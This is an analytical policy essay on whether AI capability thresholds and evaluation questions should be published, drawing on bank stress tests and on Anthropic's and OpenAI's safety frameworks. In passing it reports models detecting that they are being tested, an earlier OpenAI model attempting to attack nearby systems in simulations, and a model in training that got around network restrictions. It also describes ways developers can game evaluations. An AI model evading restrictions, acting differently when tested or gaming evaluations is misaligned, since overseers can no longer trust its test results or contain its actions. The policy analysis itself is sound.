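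The comparison with chips would be much closer if crossing a compute threshold could stop a company from selling its model. A law that required a licence before release, and let the government refuse one, could put all of a product's revenue at risk. A developer might then build a noticeably weaker model to stay below the threshold, just as Nvidia made a weaker chip to keep its Chinese customers.

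## Should the tests be published as well as the rules?

Nvidia could bring the H20 within about 1% of a legal limit because the Commerce Department had published both the limit and the formula for measuring a chip. A regulator that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities can instead publish the rule, including the abilities that call for safeguards, and withhold its test questions. The developer then knows its duties but can't prepare for particular questions. Whether this makes models safer depends on how developers respond to not knowing the questions.

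### Announced and unannounced tests

Schools face the same choice, because teachers who know what an exam will cover may teach nothing else. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared exams to police patrols on a long road. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their positions secret, a driver weighs the gain from speeding against the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol. That comparison is the same on every mile, so the driver obeys the limit on the whole road or on none of it.

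Suppose a safety policy covers 100 hazard areas and evaluators can afford to test 10 of them. It costs the developer $2 million to prepare an area, which here means making the model safe in it. The developer pays a penalty for each tested area in which the model fails. If the evaluators choose the areas at random and in secret, leaving an area unprepared costs the developer, on average,

penalty × 10/100

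With a penalty of $50 million, the expected penalty is $5 million per unprepared area, so the developer prepares all 100. With a penalty of $10 million, it is $1 million, and the developer prepares none. If the evaluators announce the ten areas in advance, the developer prepares only those ten in both cases. Secrecy therefore helps only if the penalty is above $20 million. Between $2 million and $20 million, secrecy does harm, because the developer would have prepared the ten areas if they had been announced. Below $2 million, the developer prepares nothing either way.

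The evaluators can also announce a group of areas but keep secret which ten they will test. With a $10 million penalty and a group of 49, each area has about a 20% chance of being tested. The expected penalty per area is then $2.04 million, just enough to make the developer prepare all 49. The table shows how many areas the developer prepares under each policy.

| Penalty per failed area | Ten secret areas out of 100 | Ten announced areas | Ten secret areas from an announced group |
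|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3 million | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| $10 million | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| $50 million | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The developer ignores the areas outside the group, so the evaluators would want the group to include the most dangerous areas. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a related result for policing. When police want to minimise crime, their best strategy can include random crackdowns, which concentrate surveillance in certain periods.

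Fines under current American law are too small for full secrecy to work in this example. New York and Illinois don't fine developers just for failing a capability test. Even if they did, at their maximum of $3 million per failed area, evaluators would have to test 67 of the 100 areas before secrecy gave the developer a reason to prepare any of them. But a failed test can cost a company much more than a fine. If it causes a five-week delay to a product that earns $10 million a week, the company loses $50 million.

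Preparation also costs some developers more than others. A small company without its own specialists might have to spend $6 million per area. It would prepare for ten areas if they were announced, but for none under secret testing with a $50 million penalty. Lazear draws a similar conclusion about pupils who find learning difficult, and recommends telling them exactly what the test requires.

The example assumes that preparing for a test makes a model safer, just as drivers slow down near a patrol car. But a developer that knows the exact questions could train its model to refuse only those and leave the rest of the area unsafe, so ten announced tests might make fewer than ten areas safe. Evaluators should therefore announce the areas they will test but not the questions, even when penalties are low.

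### Leaked questions and faulty ones

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, is an example of a public test that lost its value. Each problem asks a model to fix a real bug in open-source software, and automatic checks hidden from the model determine whether the fix works. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it stopped reporting scores on the test because some answers had leaked into training data and some problems were faulty.

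To look for leaks, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model prompt three other models about each problem: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a solution had to use a parameter that the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

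OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the checks rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original fix, and in 18.8%, they required features that the problem statement never mentioned. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 were faulty. OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, but an outside group, Epoch AI, also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

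Leaked answers make a model look more capable, while faulty questions usually make it look less capable. On a test for dangerous abilities, faulty questions are therefore the greater worry. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of tasks, and 16% of the tasks reject correct answers. A model that can really do 58% of the tasks would score

0.58 × 0.84 ≈ 49%

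and the company would not add the safeguards. Withholding the questions would not correct this error.

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had found some leaks in that test too, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It also called for more tests that experts write in private, although these cost more to produce.

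### Taking a secret test many times

Withholding the questions does little good if a developer can take the test repeatedly and choose which result to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, has no fixed questions to leak because users write their own prompts. They compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can still tune models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

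*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real ranking also produced large gains. Even submitting identical models could give a company an advantage, because some would score higher by luck.

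On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer could gain in the same way by publishing its lowest score. Imagine a test with 20 tasks in which 10 successes trigger safeguards. A model that succeeds 55% of the time has about a 25% chance of scoring below 10 in a single attempt. If the developer makes ten independent attempts and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%

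A developer can take a test repeatedly and report only the most favorable result, without seeing the questions or changing the model. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and counting every result.

### Who sees the questions

Evaluators withhold questions from some people and share them with others. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, divides its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can practise on the public set. The foundation uses a semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the developers' servers and trusting the companies not to keep them. It reserves a fully private set for its prize contest, where contestants submit their programs and the organisers run them without an internet connection.

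Most of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, was secret from the public and from OpenAI's competitors but not from OpenAI, which publishes its scores on the test. OpenAI paid for the original problems and owns most of them. In early 2025, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set. Other developers could see only a few published examples.

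A regulator testing for dangerous capabilities would want auditors, but not the developer, to see the questions. That is difficult if the developer runs the model on its own computers, since every question passes through them. The evaluator could run the model itself, but the developer would have to hand over a copy of its most valuable product. Some questions also need to stay secret from the public, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon.

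Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety even if nobody has leaked the questions.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The fullest debate outside AI about publishing a test concerns the stress tests of American banks. The government first ran these tests in 2009 as an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). Congress later required the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to test every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession.

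The Federal Reserve writes a scenario for an imaginary recession and uses 21 models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank must hold above the basic minimum. This extra requirement, the stress capital buffer, is the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year's planned dividends, according to the Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). If the models project that capital will fall from 12% to 9% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and dividends are worth 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%.

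This formula was public, and so was much of the test. The Fed published the scenario by 15 February each year, but the main test used each bank's accounts from the previous 31 December, so a bank couldn't improve its result by rearranging its loans after reading the scenario. From 2019, the Fed also described the structure of its models and listed their main variables, but it withheld details a bank needed to calculate its own result.

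In 2024, the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League, the Bank Policy Institute and other groups sued the Fed because they considered its testing too opaque, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish full documentation of its models every year, including their equations and coefficients. It would also ask for comments on each year's scenarios and any important change to the models.

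#### The arguments on each side

The Fed's proposal listed four benefits. Publication would make the Fed more accountable and give people more confidence that the tests were fair. Academics, analysts and banks could find mistakes in the models. Banks could plan better because they would know how a new line of business would affect their capital requirement. Investors could judge a bank's risks more accurately. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the changes would "finally close the book on an opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework".

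Michael Barr, a Fed governor who held Bowman's post before her, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) argued that banks would use the published models to game the test. They could buy riskier assets where the models underestimated the risk, or make temporary trades that reduced their losses in the test but wouldn't protect them in a real crisis. If many banks bought the same favoured assets, the test could create a new danger to the financial system.

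Barr also expected the comment process to weaken the models over time. Banks would object to anything that raised their capital requirements and ignore mistakes that lowered them. AI developers would have a similar incentive if a regulator invited comments on a capability test. They would challenge questions that made their models look dangerous and have little reason to report questions too hard for a dangerous model to answer.

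Some of Barr's evidence doesn't bear on whether to publish the models, because it concerns changes to them that the Fed could have made in secret. He calculated that changes to three groups of models would make banks' capital after a crisis look about $115 billion higher. The Fed said that another change, to the model of banks' revenue, would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. His point about gaming bears more directly on publication, and he noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase. But neither he nor the Fed estimated the size of the increase.

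Senator Elizabeth Warren had already objected to a related plan to make the capital requirement steadier from year to year. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, according to Banking Dive. Her point is close to Lazear's argument for secret patrols. A bank that knows the models can prepare for the crisis they describe instead of having to be ready for many kinds. Stress tests also carry the large penalties that secrecy needs to work, since a slightly higher buffer can tie up billions of dollars at a large bank.

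#### The outcome

In February 2026, before it had finished its new rules, the Fed decided to leave banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027 while it waited for public feedback (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). He had warned that the comment process would make the tests stagnate, and he saw the unchanged buffers as an example.

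The Fed approved the final rules in late September by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* (TNOnline). Each year the Fed will invite comments on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028, it will set each bank's buffer using the average of its last two test results. The Fed expects these changes to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

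The final rules also leave banks with some uncertainty. Each year the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two hypothetical market shocks and use whichever causes the bigger loss. A bank that arranged its trades to survive one shock could still do badly in the other.

*Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the banking groups told a court on 3 December that they were dropping their lawsuit. The supporters of publication won, but nobody yet knows whether they were right about its effects. The first test under the final rules is due in 2027, and researchers can then check whether banks move into the assets for which the published models project the smallest losses.

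#### How far the comparison applies to AI

The banks had a strong case for seeing the models because the results directly affected a legal requirement. A bank could know the formula for its buffer and still not know how much capital it would need, so the models were effectively part of the rule. An AI developer would have a similar complaint if failing a secret test automatically stopped it from releasing an AI model. Its complaint would be weaker if a failure led only to further investigation, in which the developer could see the evidence and respond.

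Barr similarly preferred to separate banks' stress test from their capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. The Fed could then have kept its models secret and changed them freely, because they would no longer have determined a bank's legal duties. But a test with no consequences gives companies little reason to prepare.

AI evaluators can also replace leaked questions with new ones on the same subject without changing the rule, though this is expensive if only a few experts can write them. The Fed mostly lacks this option. It uses the same models for years, so once it has published them, banks can use them until the models change substantially. Barr objected that the Fed had published its models in full, which it couldn't undo, before it heard whether people thought this was wise.

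The Fed tests banks on their accounts from a fixed date, and a similar rule could work for AI. A developer could submit a final version of its model before the evaluator chose the questions, and the evaluator would have to test that version. Publishing the questions afterwards could not change the result, though it would help developers prepare later models.

### What secrecy costs

Publishing a test lets outsiders find and correct its faulty questions. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept only 500. At least 82 of those were still faulty. OpenAI and Epoch AI could examine the problems later because they were public. An evaluator who keeps a test secret and checks it less carefully may never learn that it marks correct answers wrong.

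Evaluators could reduce this drawback by publishing a random sample of the questions and dropping them from the test. If a test had 500 questions and 16% were faulty, a sample of 50 would contain about eight faulty ones. Outsiders could then estimate the error rate for the whole test, although they wouldn't know which of the other 450 questions were faulty.

Secrecy also gives power to whoever decides who may see the questions. The preferred companies on Chatbot Arena had more chances to test their models than their competitors, and OpenAI could see FrontierMath problems that other developers couldn't. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* cites Scale AI as an example of a company that curates private tests. Scale AI has also sold training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in some of the companies whose models it ranks. A regulator would need to give every developer the same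 information and the same number of attempts, and to keep a record an auditor could check.

Finally, other researchers can't repeat a secret test. If a developer says its model scored 30% and the evaluator reports 60%, outsiders can't rerun it to find out who is right. The difference may come from the tools the model could use or the time it had, so evaluators should publish these details even when they withhold the questions. An independent auditor could rerun part of the test, and there are technical ways to prove that nobody altered the questions afterwards. But neither can replace many researchers trying the same test on different models and noticing when the results make no sense.

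Publishing old questions once the evaluator has replaced them would let researchers do some of this work later. But by then, a developer might already have released a dangerous model because a faulty test made it look safe.

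## Do companies keep to the capability thresholds they have published?

A regulator can hide test questions from a developer, but developers write most of the capability thresholds now in use and most of the tests. Outsiders can still compare a company's conduct with its published promises, and both Anthropic and OpenAI provided plenty of material for that comparison in 2026.

### How a threshold leads to safeguards

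OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual steps, first describing dangerous abilities at two levels. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that exploit them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

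OpenAI then runs automated tests. Certain scores, set in advance, indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can add slower checks, such as probing by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation.

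Each step requires judgement, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether OpenAI may release the model. The framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many". The committee considers test scores but isn't bound by them, because its decision also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical standard for this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague".

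Tests also become less informative as models improve. Suppose a model that could really help someone make a biological weapon passes a quick test 95% of the time, and a harmless but knowledgeable one passes 80% of the time. An evaluator who thought there was a 20% chance of danger should raise that to only 23% after a pass, which hardly confirms the danger. After a fail, the evaluator should lower it to 6%, so the test can still rule danger out.

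Announcing version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) says its models are in a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. The models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

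### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the next level's safeguards once a model reached a given capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires" Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models got ahead of its safety procedures.

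The first threshold with demanding requirements did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It says it built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. But that same month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, in what it called a minor revision. According to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026), it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under state pressure.

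The next threshold that Anthropic's models approached was AI R&D-4, which a model would cross by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

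Fourteen days later, version 3.0 removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic kept only the higher of its two research thresholds. A model now crosses that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to making the affirmative case, though its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, may include some of the same material.

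Version 3.0 also ended the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a table that lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic thinks, for example, that once AI can automate research, the industry should have security roughly at a level designed to stop theft by governments. For its own part, the company promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and published reports. Readers can see the gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations more easily than when a single set of promises covered everything.

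Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company could hardly meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but says this would have defeated the purpose. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost.

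Williams and Freund mention another reason, which matters for any threshold that a company judges for itself. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced it into very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The developer in the earlier example shrank its training run to avoid the burden of a compute threshold, but Anthropic could avoid a similar burden without changing the model, by resolving its doubts about the evidence in its own favour.

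Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In April it clarified that the research threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic also stated more clearly that it remains free to pause. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". It is unclear from that explanation whether the new threshold is stricter.

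According to the Greek technology site Infocom, Anthropic still postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January after dropping the commitment, in order to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Version 3.0 did not require this delay.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule than Anthropic's for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first had to apply this rule in 2026.

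| Date in 2026 | What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | High safeguards before releasing a model with High cyber ability | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution |
| 7 August | Extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical | Said it could not rule out Critical for its Astra model, tightened controls and paused Astra work that did not meet them |
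| 18 August | An expected update of the framework before any model reached Critical | Said it would revise the framework; kept its largest planned training run on hold and continued smaller ones |
| 1 September | A halt until it had specified Critical safeguards, and release only if the safeguards were sufficient | Named Astra Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient and announced a release with restricted cyber features |

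OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI acted before it was sure, whereas a company trying to avoid its own threshold would have waited for clearer results.

But OpenAI never fully halted development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new security requirements, while much other work waited. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. This is consistent with the framework if the new requirements count as its Critical standard. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they do, because the framework left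 that standard blank and OpenAI filled it in while it was already developing the model.

The update also came late. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached Critical, it was still rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An expectation is weaker than a promise, but the point of setting safeguards in advance is to avoid writing them when a product is nearly ready.

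OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites several test results to support the decision to release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted the models to cheat by attacking nearby systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but there is no published minimum for the refusal rate. The rate alone also can't show whether the safeguards were sufficient, because other protections back up the model's own refusals.

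The restrictions had a commercial cost. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

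It is hard to say how much of the August slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI attributes it to both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face attack in July. Later delays had even less to do with capability thresholds. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

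### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Both companies reserve the right to promise less if their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must publicly announce the change, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in *Path to Astra*.

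If two companies had this clause and both kept to it, they could not drive each other's safeguards down, because neither could go below the other's level. But a third developer with hardly any safeguards would let both relax to slightly above its level. The least careful company with a sufficiently capable model would then set the minimum for everyone, subject to OpenAI's condition about overall risk. That condition may not constrain them much, since one more moderately protected model adds little risk once an unprotected one is available.

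Anthropic's clause has changed more. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, also allowed this if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with weaker commitments and will adopt the stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It also says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

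A company can apply such clauses only if it knows what its competitors are doing. Published frameworks help with this, and they would also help provide the mutual assurance that Heim and Koessler hoped compute thresholds would bring. But a framework describes intended safeguards, so a company that wanted to match a rival's actual safeguards would need outside evidence that they work.

### Visible changes and broken promises

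Some people think the history of these policies shows that publishing them works. Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy, and the company explained at length why it made the biggest change. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the new version more positively, because they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one.

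Others think companies stopped keeping to their thresholds as soon as they became inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers regard version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily believe the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's piece on the forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees never described the policy as depending on other companies, and calls the move to a conditional policy "massive".

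The two views do not conflict on the main facts. Publication made the changes visible but did not prevent them. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 commitment, which it could meet at what it calls reasonable cost, and dropped the more expensive commitments before any model had clearly triggered them. OpenAI accepted a costly delay for Astra but interpreted its halt rule in a way that let some of the work continue. Neither company openly declared that a model had crossed a threshold and then ignored the consequences.

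It is less clear how much the visibility hurt Anthropic. The company lost the trust of some people who follow AI safety closely, but there is no good measure of whether it lost customers, staff or influence over lawmakers. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports. Publication could then spread weaker commitments, just as it spread the original idea.

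### What California's law adds

California's SB 53 was meant to make such promises harder to drop. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said developers would have to be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks" or face fines. But developers still write their own thresholds, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes the law's approach as "very light-touch".

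Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to California's AI safety law by writing a second document. Anthropic was the first major developer to do so, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use this Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It also said the law would ensure that companies couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly". Two months later, it openly dropped the implied promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

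Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework limits what the law can enforce, because a company can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them carries no fines. But the law also widened the range of risks Anthropic covers. Its legal framework includes nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyberattacks, all of which version 3.0 of its voluntary policy left out.

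A developer that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to write it vaguely. It is harder to prove that a company failed to take "appropriate" measures than that it broke a promise to stop training at a certain test score. The maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is small for these companies, so their lawyers probably worry more about lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity.

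OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework on 28 May and said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary, 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous level of cyber ability | Unknown flaws exploited in "many" hardened systems, or new attacks from a general goal | Almost the same wording |
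| What follows at that level | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified | "Appropriate" mitigations, and no release while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Manipulation of people | Left to other policies | Included, but "exploratory" and without developed levels |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for self-improvement; other parts still under research | Three levels, mostly "exploratory" |

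OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, describes dangerous abilities at least as clearly, but it is vaguer about what happens when a model reaches them. It allows continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, and its section on mitigations doesn't tie a particular safeguard to each level. It does cover more kinds of risk, partly because it also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice, and it adds examples of what a model at each level can do.

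The evidence that SB 53 encourages vagueness is limited. OpenAI wrote its document for the law, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Anthropic's voluntary policy also became less specific after January 2026. In it, Anthropic now asks developers for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of listing required safeguards by level, and says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will count. But Anthropic attributes this change to the difficulty of measurement, and the policy is not part of its compliance framework. A better test would be whether specific commitments disappear from the legal frameworks over several yearly reviews.

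### Proposals for federal limits

If companies loosen their thresholds because competitors don't have to follow them, a law that applies to every company would remove that reason. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed turning recent state laws, including California's, into federal rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This proposal would mainly extend the duty to publish. Two proposals from Anthropic go further and would let the government stop a model.

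The first is a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the largest developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

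The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The figures resemble those in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but California uses them to help decide what a company must assess and report.

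This threshold is based on harm rather than capability. A model like Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems and still pose no imminent risk if its safeguards worked, so the developer could defend itself by showing that the safeguards worked. A developer would find it hard to avoid such a rule by cutting compute or having its model fail a particular test. But the rule leaves a lot open to dispute in court. A 1% chance of $200 billion in damage is an expected loss of $2 billion, and the reported wording doesn't settle whether a 1% chance is enough. "Imminent" might also exclude a danger that will take a year to develop.

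The bill would limit the government as well as the companies. No other department or agency could suspend a model, and certain state laws would be overridden. CNA reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which gives the company its own reasons to want a narrow test for suspensions and a judge involved. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House that summer.

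Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something broader on 30 November. According to Infocom, he asked Congress for five rules:

- companies would assess the risks of training and internal use as well as of release;
- government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees;
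- a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones;
- the government could block training or use when a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The states could add stricter rules, whereas the October draft would override some state rules. Some of this is already law in Europe, where the AI Act has required adversarial testing and risk mitigation since August 2025, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* after an earlier call by Amodei.

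The last of Amodei's rules is close to the pause commitment that Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would apply to every company and the government would enforce it. That would address both competitors who ignore the threshold and a company's incentive to judge its own model leniently. The zone of ambiguity would remain, because officials would have to use the same uncertain tests to decide whether a model had passed the limit.

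Anthropic is again committing to less on its own than it recommends for all companies. It plans to try a waiting period of 14 days, about a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because a single company that abandons its commitments could put the public at risk.

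## Ways of disclosing thresholds and tests

A government that sets limits for AI companies has to decide how much of each limit to publish. The EU and California have already written into law some of the options between full disclosure and secrecy. These options guard against different ways a limit can lose force, so a regulator could combine several.

| Design | What the public can see | What it guards against | Main cost | In use in late 2026? |
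|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published line, with a power to designate models below it | The line, the criteria and a list of covered models | Avoidance, and strong models that need little compute | Developers are less certain of their duties | EU, though apparently not yet used on any model |
| Published line, with yearly advice to the legislature | The line and the advice | Drift | Slow changes | California; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
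| Line that follows the largest training run | The formula and its current value | A growing list of covered models | Misses strong models that need little compute | Not for AI |
| Secret criteria for choosing whom to check | The duties | Avoidance | Favouritism is harder to detect | US tax audits |
| Fresh questions and surprise timing | The subjects and scoring method | Preparation for a known test | Experts must keep writing questions | Some private AI benchmarks |
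| Questions open only to approved evaluators | The rules and a summary of results | Preparation for a known test | Leaks | Partly, in the EU and California |
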